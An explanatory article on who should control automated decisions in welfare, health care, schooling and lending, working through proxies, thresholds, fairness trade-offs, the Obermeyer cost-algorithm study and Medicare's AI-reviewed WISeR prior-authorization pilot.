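# Automated decisions in health, education, public benefits and finance, and who should control them

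## What is automated decision-making, and who makes which decisions in it?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to produce the score or recommendation that mainly determines it. Examples include a bank's computer that refuses a loan within seconds, and a program that ranks hospital patients by their risk of getting worse, if nurses rely on the ranking to decide whom to visit. A database that only stores patients' files doesn't count, because it neither makes nor recommends a decision. Hospitals, health insurers, schools, welfare offices and lenders all use automated decision-making. Some of their systems use recent AI, and others use simple arithmetic.

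Computer scientists and data scientists build these systems, and organisations sometimes leave every question about them to these technical experts because the systems are software, a habit we can call technical deference. One objection is that domain experts (people with training or experience in the field where the decision falls) should decide instead, since doctors know more about illness than programmers do, and caseworkers know more about poverty. Another is that the public should decide instead of either group, because it pays for many of the systems and lives with the results. Both objections are vague until we specify what there is to decide, and a single case shows how much that is.

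### One application, from form to appeal

Dana Reyes, an invented applicant, asks a welfare office for help with her rent. She fills in a form with her wages, rent and the people she lives with. The office's software adds the payroll records, earlier applications and old addresses that the state already has for her.

A statistical model turns all this into a risk score, an estimate of how likely an outcome is for one person. Its developers fitted it to several years of past applications, so an application that resembles the ones that went wrong gets a high score. Reyes gets 0.34. If the score is accurate, about 34 of every 100 applications with that score go wrong.

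The model's target, the outcome its developers trained it to predict, defines what counts as going wrong. The office wants to know who is not entitled to the money, but no file records that. The developers instead used the closest thing the files do record, which is whether an investigator noted an overpayment within a year. This is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and the two can differ. Investigators find overpayments only where they look, so if they looked mostly at one part of town during those years, applicants from there may score high even if they cheat no more than anyone else. In addition, some of the overpayments were the office's own mistakes.

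The office has set a threshold of 0.30. Above it, the software holds the payment, asks the applicant for payslips and passes the file to a caseworker. The caseworker sees the warning and a month in which Reyes's wages doubled, and refuses the application. Reyes appeals. A second official reads the payslips, finds that the extra money was back pay from an old dispute with her employer, and grants the benefit. The appeal corrects the decision in her case but does not change the model, so the next applicant with back pay will get the same warning.

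Reyes was a false positive, because the system flagged someone it should not have. A false negative is someone it should have flagged but did not. Suppose the office gets 10,000 applications a month, 500 of them should fail, and it has the staff to check 300. If the system flags 300 and 30% of those flags are right, the checks catch 90 bad applications, hold up 210 good ones and miss 410 bad ones. Checking 300 at random would catch about 15. Lowering the threshold until the system flags 1,000 applications might catch 200 of the 500, but it would put 800 people in Reyes's position. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so somebody has to decide how many wrongly delayed rent payments to accept for each bad payment caught.

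In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) use the same proportions in an example about lead hazards in homes. If 5% of households have hazards, a model that is right 30% of the time does far better than random inspection but is still wrong 70% of the time. Drawing on more than a hundred projects, they describe limits on staff as inherent in public policy. For example, one mental health team could take on only 200 people at a time, and one team of inspectors could visit about 300 rental buildings a month. Staff capacity then puts the threshold at the 200th or 300th name, so it can be set without anyone weighing the two errors against each other.

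### Kinds of software, and how much they decide

The software used in automated decisions can be a statistical model or a set of fixed rules, which are older and still common. For example, a rule might refuse an application if household income exceeds a limit. People write these rules, and anyone with access to them can trace a refusal to the rule that produced it. Fixed rules can still cause harm, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple income averaging to bill welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe.

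A statistical model gets its rules from past data. The developers choose the data, the target and the method, but nobody explicitly chooses the resulting weights. With a complex model, it can be hard to say why Reyes got 0.34 and her neighbour 0.24.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. They can turn a caseworker's notes or a medical record into a summary or a recommendation. Their output is usually prose, so there may be no threshold to set and no obvious error rate to look up. A summary that omits back pay, for example, can settle a case even though nobody regards it as a decision.

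Systems also differ in whether their output takes effect automatically (full automation) or goes to a person who then decides (decision support). Amarasinghe and colleagues say most uses in public policy are decision support, but they treat the model and the official acting on it as one decision-making unit.

Health insurers describe themselves in much the same way. In the *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 54 of 84 companies reported that none of their AI models run without human intervention, and only three put the share above 5%. The survey results were published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators set common standards. These are shares of models, so a company could report a small share even if one automated model handled most of its cases. One insurer complained that the question was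 poorly worded, and asked whether it should count decisions or weigh them by impact.

Under UK data protection rules as they stood in early 2025, an organisation could not make a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, but the ban did not apply if a person was meaningfully involved. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* describes a tool that the Department for Work and Pensions uses on claims for employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. The tool offers a matching profile, and an agent then reviews the case. The department concedes in its risk assessment that the agent's decision is less meaningful if the agent simply accepts the tool's suggestion.

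Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Reyes's caseworker may have shown some of this bias. Human review is a person's check of the output before it takes effect, and it can range from reading the file afresh to just clicking to approve the output.

### How common these systems are

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive models in their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. The most common use was to estimate how ill inpatients would become. Generative AI is newer in hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals used it and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of health systems use at least one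 AI application, up from 59% in 2025. But that figure comes from a market research firm's poll of executives at 120 systems, and the application may be a note-taking tool that makes no decisions about anyone.

Sixteen US states questioned 93 health insurers, most of them large, between November 2024 and January 2025, and 84% already used AI somewhere in the business (NAIC, 2025). AI affects patients most directly when it is used in prior authorization, the approval that an insurer must give before a treatment. Of 76 companies selling individual policies, 29 were using AI to review requests for approval, and four were using it to review them for denial. The 12% that NAIC's summary gives for companies using AI to deny requests includes five companies that were only researching it. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, has since begun its own trial, and *Medicare's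 AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports bitter complaints about it.

Schools use software both to grade and to predict. Essay-scoring engines were in use in 21 US states by about 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Texas introduces AI grading for standardized tests*. The Texas Tribune reported in 2024 that Texas was handing the scoring of written answers on its state tests over to computers. New Jersey officials have moved away from having both a person and a machine score each piece of writing, Government Technology reported. Teachers also use AI on their own initiative. In *Hand in Hand*, a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, 45% of teachers said they had used AI for grading in the 2024–25 school year.

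Early warning systems use attendance, behaviour and marks to estimate which pupils are likely to drop out. A large majority of US school districts have one, according to Education Week (2024). Federal figures in Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025) show that 62% of public schools use a screening tool to find pupils at risk, but such a tool can be as simple as a checklist, so the figure doesn't measure how many schools use AI.

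The extent of automation in benefit agencies is much harder to measure. British central government departments have had to publish records of their algorithmic tools since February 2024. Computer Weekly reported that a year later the public register held 47 records, more than half of them only weeks old. The count reflects how much departments disclose more than how much they automate.

Lenders have relied on credit scores for decades, and a count of lenders "using AI" would miss many of them. A traditional scorecard adds up fixed points for factors such as income and past defaults. NAIC's definition of AI excludes fixed scorecards, but a bank that refuses everyone below a certain score automates its decisions as fully as one that uses AI. A company outside the bank may also make the decision, as the EU's highest court found for scores from the German credit bureau SCHUFA that lenders rely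 on heavily.

### Three kinds of decision

Several people made decisions that led to Dana Reyes being refused, most of them long before she applied. The caseworker made a case decision, which is a decision about one person. Before that, somebody made design decisions, which are choices about how the system works and affect every applicant. They chose recorded overpayments as the target, set the threshold at 0.30 and let back pay count as ordinary wages. Earlier still, somebody made the adoption decision, which is the choice whether to use a system for a purpose. They decided that the office would score applicants for risk instead of checking a random sample or hiring more caseworkers.

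An automated system can be adopted without its users choosing it. In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 24% of teachers said that AI had appeared in an educational tool they already used. Among hospitals with predictive models in 2024, 80% got at least some of them from the company that supplies their record software. Of the hospitals that used the market leader's record software, 90% used predictive models, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Bigger hospitals may favour that vendor, which would explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital's choice of record system seems to partly determine which models it uses.

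Amarasinghe and colleagues list four groups involved with such a system: its developers, the senior people and regulators who decide whether to use it, the staff who act on its output, and the people it affects. The second group is too broad for questions of control. Managers answer for budgets and waiting times. Vendors want to sell the product and may know more about its design than its buyers do. Elected bodies, from school boards to parliaments, can require or forbid a system, and voters can remove their members.

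Domain experts don't all belong to one group, because people with the same expertise can have different jobs. One doctor treats the patient, another works for the insurer that refuses the treatment, and a third sits on the board that buys the software. A proposal that doctors should decide therefore needs to specify which doctors.

Organizations do not always leave decisions about automated systems to technical staff. Of US hospitals with predictive models in 2024, 66% said a special committee was accountable for evaluating them, 60% named department heads, and 41% named IT staff. These figures cover only evaluation, and the people formally accountable may not be the ones who do the work.

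### Three versions of the claim

The claim that domain experts should decide, and technical experts should not, can therefore mean any of these:

- On cases: a doctor, teacher, caseworker or credit officer should make the decision about each person, or at least have the power to overrule the software.
- On design: domain experts should settle what the system predicts, what data it uses and where the threshold lies.
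- On adoption: domain experts should decide whether to use a system for that purpose in the first place.

Each version can be true while the others are false, because they depend on different things. The version about cases depends largely on the factual question of whether professionals make fewer mistakes than the software or catch its mistakes. If caseworkers overrule the model more or less at random, Reyes gains little from having a caseworker.

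The version about design depends on how much these choices require knowledge of the field, and how much they require statistics or a judgement about whose losses matter more. Caseworkers know what back pay looks like on a payslip, but it is less obvious that they should decide how many late rent payments are acceptable in order to catch one improper benefit payment.

Deciding whether to adopt a system involves money, law and the interests of the professionals whose work it may check or partly replace. Teachers could be right about what essay-scoring software misses and still be poor judges of whether the state should pay for it. Someone could reasonably think that a doctor should make the final decision about each patient, that doctors and statisticians should design the tool together, and that a legislature should decide whether insurers may use it.

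The same distinction applies to the rival claim that the public should decide. Hardly anyone wants a public vote on Dana Reyes's rent, but it would be much more ordinary for a parliament to debate whether her welfare office should score applicants for risk.

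## Which choices in building a system are technical, and which are about values?

Designing a system like the one that scored Dana Reyes involves at least eight choices, and somebody makes each of them, if only by accepting a default. One way to tell which are technical is to ask what would settle a disagreement about them. If two people want the same thing from the system and disagree only about which option delivers it, they can test the options on past data, and a technical expert is the right person to do that. Sometimes they also need facts that aren't in the data, such as why someone's wages might double for a month, and a caseworker is more likely to know those. If they would still disagree after seeing every test and hearing every fact, they disagree about values, and knowing more about statistics or welfare won't settle it.

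Most of the choices are mixtures. In roughly the order in which a team meets them, they are:

| Design decision | What a technical expert can settle | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| Target: the outcome to predict | How accurately a model can predict each candidate | Which candidate best matches the purpose of the programme |
| Data: the past cases to learn from | Where the records have gaps, errors or breaks | Whether the past decisions deserve repeating |
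| Features: the facts about each person that go in | How much each fact improves prediction of the target | Which facts may count against someone |
| Model: the statistical method | How it performs on new cases | How much accuracy to give up for a model that officials can follow |
| Threshold: the score that triggers action | How many errors of each kind every cut-off produces | How bad each kind of error is |
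| Fairness measure: what should be equal between groups | Which measures can hold at the same time | Which one to give up |
| Capacity: how many cases staff can take | What each extra place or caseworker would achieve | How much to spend |
| Appeal: how someone contests the result | How often appeals succeed, and for whom | Who bears the cost of waiting |

### The target

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from US hospitals. Many of them run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had access that outsiders rarely get to the inputs, target and scores of one such algorithm, along with the later health of the patients.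 By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the US each year.

The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

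The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The scores were a much worse guide to illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination.

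To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a corrected list, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the white and Black patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically put forward for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is an ideal, because the simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

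Comparing accuracy could not settle which target to use, because each model was best at predicting its own. The patients whom the cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the illness model, while the illness model was better at predicting illness. An engineer can produce those figures but can't use them to determine whether the programme exists to save money or to treat the sickest people. Cost was a defensible target, since the programme aimed partly to reduce spending and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that openly wanted to save money might have kept it, but hospitals were wrong to treat a forecast of spending as a measure of need.

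The case gives mixed support to the idea that doctors should choose the target. Obermeyer and colleagues write that better targets require "deep understanding of the domain", but the doctors who used the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Finding the problem took a statistical comparison across thousands of patients.

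The vendor then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. With the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost. At equal scores, Black patients in the vendor's data had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients under the original target and 7,758 more under the new one, a fall of 84%. New York's regulators told the company Optum to stop using its algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Yet more than four years after the study was published, Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. Obermeyer proposed that developers state exactly what their product predicts, so that nobody can sell a cost predictor as a measure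 of health needs, and that buyers check its accuracy on independent data.

Technical experts can also help choose the target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a statistical method for spotting a distorted target, and tests it on the choice between costs and chronic conditions with a sample of only 1,024 patients. The method can only compare targets that someone has already thought of.

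US rules don't fit this kind of bias well. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), from the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains an HHS rule that, from May 2025, requires federally funded hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination in tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability. The rule would probably cover the cost algorithm, which used age and sex, but a hospital that searched the algorithm's inputs for race would have found nothing. HHS said in June 2026 that the rule's protections against race discrimination still applied after a court struck out other parts. A month later, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded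 programmes. That liability covers practices that harm one group more, even unintentionally. HHS will now consider statistical disparities only as evidence of intent, and a developer who picks cost because it is in the records may have no intent to discriminate.

### Data, features and the model

A model trained on past decisions tends to repeat them, so choosing the training data is partly a choice about which decisions to repeat. Technical experts can find missing records and test whether a model fitted to 2019 data still works in 2024. If it doesn't, they are less likely to know why, but a caseworker might know which rule change was responsible. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) quotes a manager in the Dutch public sector who could not get reliable predictions "because the social domain changes all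 the time". Jim Guszcza, a data scientist for 25 years, told the Rockefeller Foundation in 2023 that designing the right dataset is typically more of a social science problem than a computer science one, and that domain experts should help decide what to optimise.

Choosing features is less technical than it looks. A developer can test whether adding a feature improves predictions, but they may improve for the proxy the model is trained to predict and get worse for the outcome that matters. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, compare two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, that person is also less likely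 to offend in future. A model trained to predict arrests, if it includes the neighbourhood, still gives them the higher score, because police there will go on making more arrests. Adding the neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests and worse at predicting crime.

Their general condition is that developers should leave a feature out if, holding the other features fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Reyes's office might face this with postcodes, if its investigators searched mostly in one part of town. Developers can calculate the correlation with the proxy, but they usually can't observe the true outcome, so the decision often rests on assumptions that nobody can verify, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who knows where the investigators went can make those assumptions better than someone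 who has only the spreadsheet. This is probably the best argument for involving domain experts in design, because their knowledge here could make the system more accurate, whatever anyone's values are.

Technical experts' claim to control is strongest in choosing and testing the model. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have worked out these error rates.

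Testing also takes skill in choosing what to measure. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 people who worked on predictive models for governments in five countries, mostly as modellers or project managers. A modeller in a regional police department described a system for predicting car accidents that looked great to senior managers because it seemed almost 100% accurate. It scored that high only because very few of its 40 million records involved a crash, and only 20% of its warnings were right.

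Even so, the most accurate model isn't always the right choice. Staff at two tax agencies told Veale and colleagues that they had the skills to build complex models such as neural networks but often used simpler ones, because they had to explain the models to the officials who relied on them. How much accuracy to give up for an explanation depends on what the officials and the taxpayers need the explanation for.

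### The threshold

With the threshold, a little algebra shows exactly where the technical part ends. Suppose that an application has a probability q of being one that should fail. If the office holds the payment, it makes a mistake whenever the applicant is entitled to the money, which has probability 1 − q. Call the cost of that false positive C_FP. If the office pays, it makes a mistake with probability q, at a cost of C_FN, the cost of a false negative. Holding the payment has the lower expected cost when

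(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN

Adding q × C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives the rule for when to act:

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and Reyes, who scored 0.34, gets her rent. If missing a bad application is nine times as bad as delaying a good one, the threshold is 0.1, and the software stops her payment along with many others. Her office's actual threshold of 0.30 makes sense if missing a bad application is about 2.3 times as bad as delaying a good one. Perhaps nobody there believes this, and someone chose 0.30 because it is a round number.

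The rule assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, which engineers can test by checking whether about 30% of the applications that score 0.30 go wrong. It also assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that all mistakes of the same kind are equally bad. The last assumption is clearly false for rent, since a month's delay annoys a tenant with savings but may lead to eviction for one without.

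Data can help an office set the costs, but can't determine them. The office could find out how many tenants fall into arrears after a delay, and how much money it loses on the average improper payment. It can't learn from data how many evictions are worth a million dollars in recovered overpayments. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites published estimates of such ratios for tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. These estimates put the cost of missing a reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times the cost of a false alarm. By the rule above, those two figures give thresholds of 28% and 6%, so even someone who trusts the research still has most of the decision to make.

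The right ratio also depends on what happens to the people above the threshold. Dankloff and colleagues point out that accusing an innocent person of fraud can be worse than missing a fraudster, while in a programme that offers help, missing someone in need can be worse than helping someone less vulnerable. With a ratio of 9:1 for an accusation and 1:9 for an offer of help, the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.1. Reyes's office uses the same threshold for asking for payslips and for holding the rent. Sending payslips takes an honest applicant a few minutes, so the office could sensibly ask for them at a much lower score than it holds the money. A good caseworker might notice this before a programmer did, but either could work out the consequences.

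### The fairness measure

An organisation may also want its system to treat two groups equally, and then it has to decide what should be equal. This problem became famous through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants in the US on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because similar shares of the people rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, a program whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both can't also have equal error rates.

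The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that really has the outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the system's flags that are right.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of real cases that the system misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags anyway.

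The equation follows from counting people. Suppose a district has 1,000 applicants and 10% of applications should fail. With an FNR of 0.4, the system catches 60 of the 100 applications that should fail. With a PPV of 0.5, half of its flags are wrong, so it also flags 60 of the 900 people who are entitled to the money, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In a district of the same size where 20% of applications should fail, the same PPV and FNR produce 120 correct flags and 120 wrong ones. The wrong flags fall on 800 entitled people, a false positive rate of 15%. An entitled applicant there is more than twice as likely to have the rent held up, even though the flags are equally reliable in both districts and the system misses the same share of applications that should fail.

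Better engineering can make all of these errors rarer. If the PPV rises to 0.8 and the FNR falls to 0.2, the false positive rates drop to 2.2% and 5%. But the second is still 2.25 times the first, because with equal PPV and FNR the ratio depends only on the base rates. As long as the base rates differ, the gap closes only if every flag is right, which makes both false positive rates zero. Engineers could instead make the false positive rates equal and let the PPV or FNR differ. Suppose they lowered the second district's rate to the first district's original 6.7% while still catching 120 bad applications. About 69% of the flags in the second district would be right, compared with 50% in the first, so a caseworker who gave every flag the same weight would be too hard on the first district or too easy on the second.

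Which equality to give up depends on whose complaint seems most serious. An official who acts on the flags has reason to want them equally reliable, and an honest applicant has reason to want the same risk of a wrongful hold as anyone else. Chouldechova writes that fairness "is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", which seems right, although statistics were needed to show that the choice existed. Domain experts can help by asking whether the base rates really differ. If investigators looked twice as hard in the second district, its recorded rate could be double even though people there behaved no differently, and the office's own inspections would have created the conflict.

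### Capacity and appeals

When staff can't act on everyone above the threshold, capacity sets the cut-off. An office can still work out which threshold it would choose by weighing the harm of missing a bad application against the harm of delaying a good one, and compare the two. Suppose Reyes's office has enough caseworkers to check every application that scores above 0.2. If its view of those harms implies a threshold of 0.1, there are applications between 0.1 and 0.2 that it thinks it should check but can't, which is an argument for hiring. If its view implies 0.5, it should leave some staff time unused, because holding up people who score between 0.2 and 0.5 does more harm than good. Engineers can estimate how many bad applications another caseworker would catch, and how that compares with the gain from a better model, but they don't control the budget.

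The appeal process comes last, but it affects the choice of threshold. If Reyes can get her money back within two days, a false positive harms her much less than if the appeal takes three months, and a lower threshold is easier to defend. If the office keeps paying her while she appeals, a false positive harms her even less, but the office loses more money on appeals that fail.

Developers can make appeals more useful by recording which facts raised a score and by adding successful appeals to the data, so that back pay eventually stops triggering warnings. They should not assume that the remaining refusals were correct, because the records count a refusal as correct if the person never appeals. An adviser on a Dutch system that gave inspectors lists of possible fraud cases raised this problem with Dankloff and colleagues. The adviser asked whether someone the system seemed to have flagged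 correctly had really cheated or had just struggled with the forms. To find out, someone has to read the file or call the applicant.

### Who makes these choices in practice

Developers seem to make many of the choices about values, often because nobody else does. Dankloff and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, for about an hour each. Ten worked on social security and one on education. The researchers coded the transcripts for who did what, and developers came up most often for every kind of task except using the finished system. The researchers conclude that developers choose features and balance false positives against false negatives without guidance from people who know the field. One developer said that the team had defined its performance measures with the municipality, but that two team members then made the final selection. A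 manager without a technical background relied on "the technical teams' judgment" about error rates and bias, and called the question of when a model is good enough "a bit of a grey area".

This looks like technical deference, and it came at least partly from the managers. Not all the developers wanted it. One complained that the municipality was "too loosely involved", and another wanted to bring in other people earlier to look for sources of bias.

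The study is small, though, and can't show how common the pattern is. All the projects were Dutch, and the researchers found participants through a government list of projects and personal referrals. Of the 11 participants, only three were developers; five were managers and three were advisers. The counts show how often participants mentioned a role, which is a rough guide to who made the decisions. A remark that a group was missing from a phase could also count as a mention of that group. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have forgotten some of the people involved. The specific accounts of who chose what are better evidence than the counts.

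Modellers accused of deciding too much can reply that welfare offices were trading off wrongful payments against wrongful refusals long before they had software, but nobody wrote down how. If one caseworker pays doubtful claims and another refuses them, they are applying different thresholds, and probably neither could say what theirs is. A modeller has to set the threshold as a number, which other people can then dispute.

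Some modellers do show their clients the numbers. One contractor told Veale and colleagues about building a risk score for knife crime among gang members. The contractor first agreed on a target accuracy of about 75% with the police department, then built the model with and without sensitive variables and let the department decide whether the extra predictive power justified using them. A force that relied on its officers' instincts would not have had this comparison. Researchers writing for Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI studied the formula that adjusts Medicare's payments to health plans. They measured the gap between predicted and actual spending for each racial and ethnic group, proposed targets for fair spending, and developed two algorithms to meet them, so a policymaker who dislikes a target can now ask for a different one.

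The reply is a good one, but it only helps the people who see the numbers. The contractor showed the two versions to its client, the police. In the Dutch interviews, the people affected by the systems came up 22 times, against 189 for developers. One participant recalled consulting citizens about a municipality's model and getting "a general no to technology instead of asking a targeted question". It is hard to ask a targeted question about a threshold without knowing what it is or what assumptions about costs went into it.

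## Who decides when AI reviews requests for medical care?

Original Medicare, the branch of Medicare that pays doctors and hospitals directly, has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating someone, though private insurers often do. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot that extends this requirement, called prior authorization, to 13 more services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies use AI to review the requests.

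Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, has for several years driven two and a half hours every quarter to get a spinal injection for back pain. Tahir reports that on one of these trips, in February, Curry learned he now needed approval first. He returned about a month later for the injection, bringing his total driving time to 10 hours. The clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

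### How a request moves through WISeR

CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) invited companies to apply and listed the services planned for the model. They include steroid injections in the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of vertebrae in the neck, keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. CMS looked for services that have published coverage rules and that other insurers already review, and it tried to leave out any for which a delay would put patients at risk. It also chose some partly because they were easier to automate.

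A doctor who wants approval sends the request and the patient's records to the state's WISeR contractor, directly or through the regional company that processes Medicare claims. The contractor's software and clinical staff check the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the contractor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

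If a request is approved, Medicare will normally pay the claim. The approval lasts 120 days. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition. The doctor can also go ahead with the treatment, but the claims processor will then refuse to pay, and the doctor or patient has to appeal. Doctors can also skip the request, and the contractor then reviews the claim after the treatment but before Medicare pays. The patient doesn't have to wait for a decision, but the clinic risks not being paid. From July 2026, contractors were due to start exempting doctors who had made at least ten requests and had an approval rate of 90% or more.

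CMS requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal but lets the software approve requests by itself. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is automatic approval wherever possible. Clinicians therefore review the decisions where a mistake would hurt the patient most. How much this helps depends on how carefully they read the files. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in bulk without opening the files.

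### How the contractors earn money

A contractor earns nothing for approving a request. For each refusal that stands, it earns a share of what Medicare would probably have spent:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 25% × m

- B is the benchmark, the average amount that Medicare recently paid in the state when a patient had the treatment, including most other services on the same bill.
- d is the discount, the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, before the pilot.
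- m is the quality multiplier, which is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's quality score.

Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $2,000 on average and the discount is 10%. A contractor with a good score earns $450 for refusing it, and one with the worst possible score earns $405.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against wrongful refusals. The contractor loses the whole payment if an appeal succeeds or if it approves a resubmission, and it bears the cost of handling resubmissions. Whether this makes a doubtful refusal unprofitable depends on how often doctors fight it. Call the payment P, the chance of a reversal r, and the average extra cost of handling the dispute c. Refusing earns (1 − r) × P − c on average, and approving earns nothing, so refusing pays better whenever

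r < 1 − c/P

If P is $450 and c is $45, refusing pays better unless doctors overturn at least 90% of such refusals.

CMS also audits the contractors' decisions and uses the results in their quality scores. A bad score lowers a contractor's pay for all its refusals that quarter, including the correct ones, so it can cost the contractor far more than $45. But the loss is limited to 10%. A contractor with 1,000 lasting refusals at $450 each earns $450,000. If its score fell to the lowest band, it would need only 112 more lasting refusals to earn the same amount. CMS can also withhold payment entirely or remove a contractor from the pilot, which are probably stronger deterrents.

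The contractors may still decide every case on its merits, but CMS pays them for refusals that stand, which is an imperfect measure of the waste it wants to avoid. A refusal can also stand because the doctor gave up asking for treatment the patient needed. The hospital algorithm that used costs as a measure of illness had a similar flaw. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional companies that normally process Medicare's claims are in a different position, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

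### Medicare's case for the pilot

Doctors have the opposite incentive, which is a large part of CMS's argument. Original Medicare pays for each service, so a clinic earns more by doing more, whether or not the patient benefits. CMS cites an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of US health spending. It also cites a much narrower estimate, from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, that Original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. That is a small fraction of Medicare's budget, but an unnecessary operation can also cause pain, bleeding or infection.

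CMS has some evidence that prior authorization works. Medicare already required it for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, and an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, even though reviewers had turned some patients down. After Medicare also began requiring it for certain outpatient procedures, such as eyelid surgery and vein treatment, its spending on them fell from $51 million in the last six months of 2019 to $35 million in the same months of 2023. These results concern prior authorization in general, and CMS described the evidence for the newer technology as "nascent".

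The first study of WISeR itself appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with others over the first six months. According to the summary in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop.

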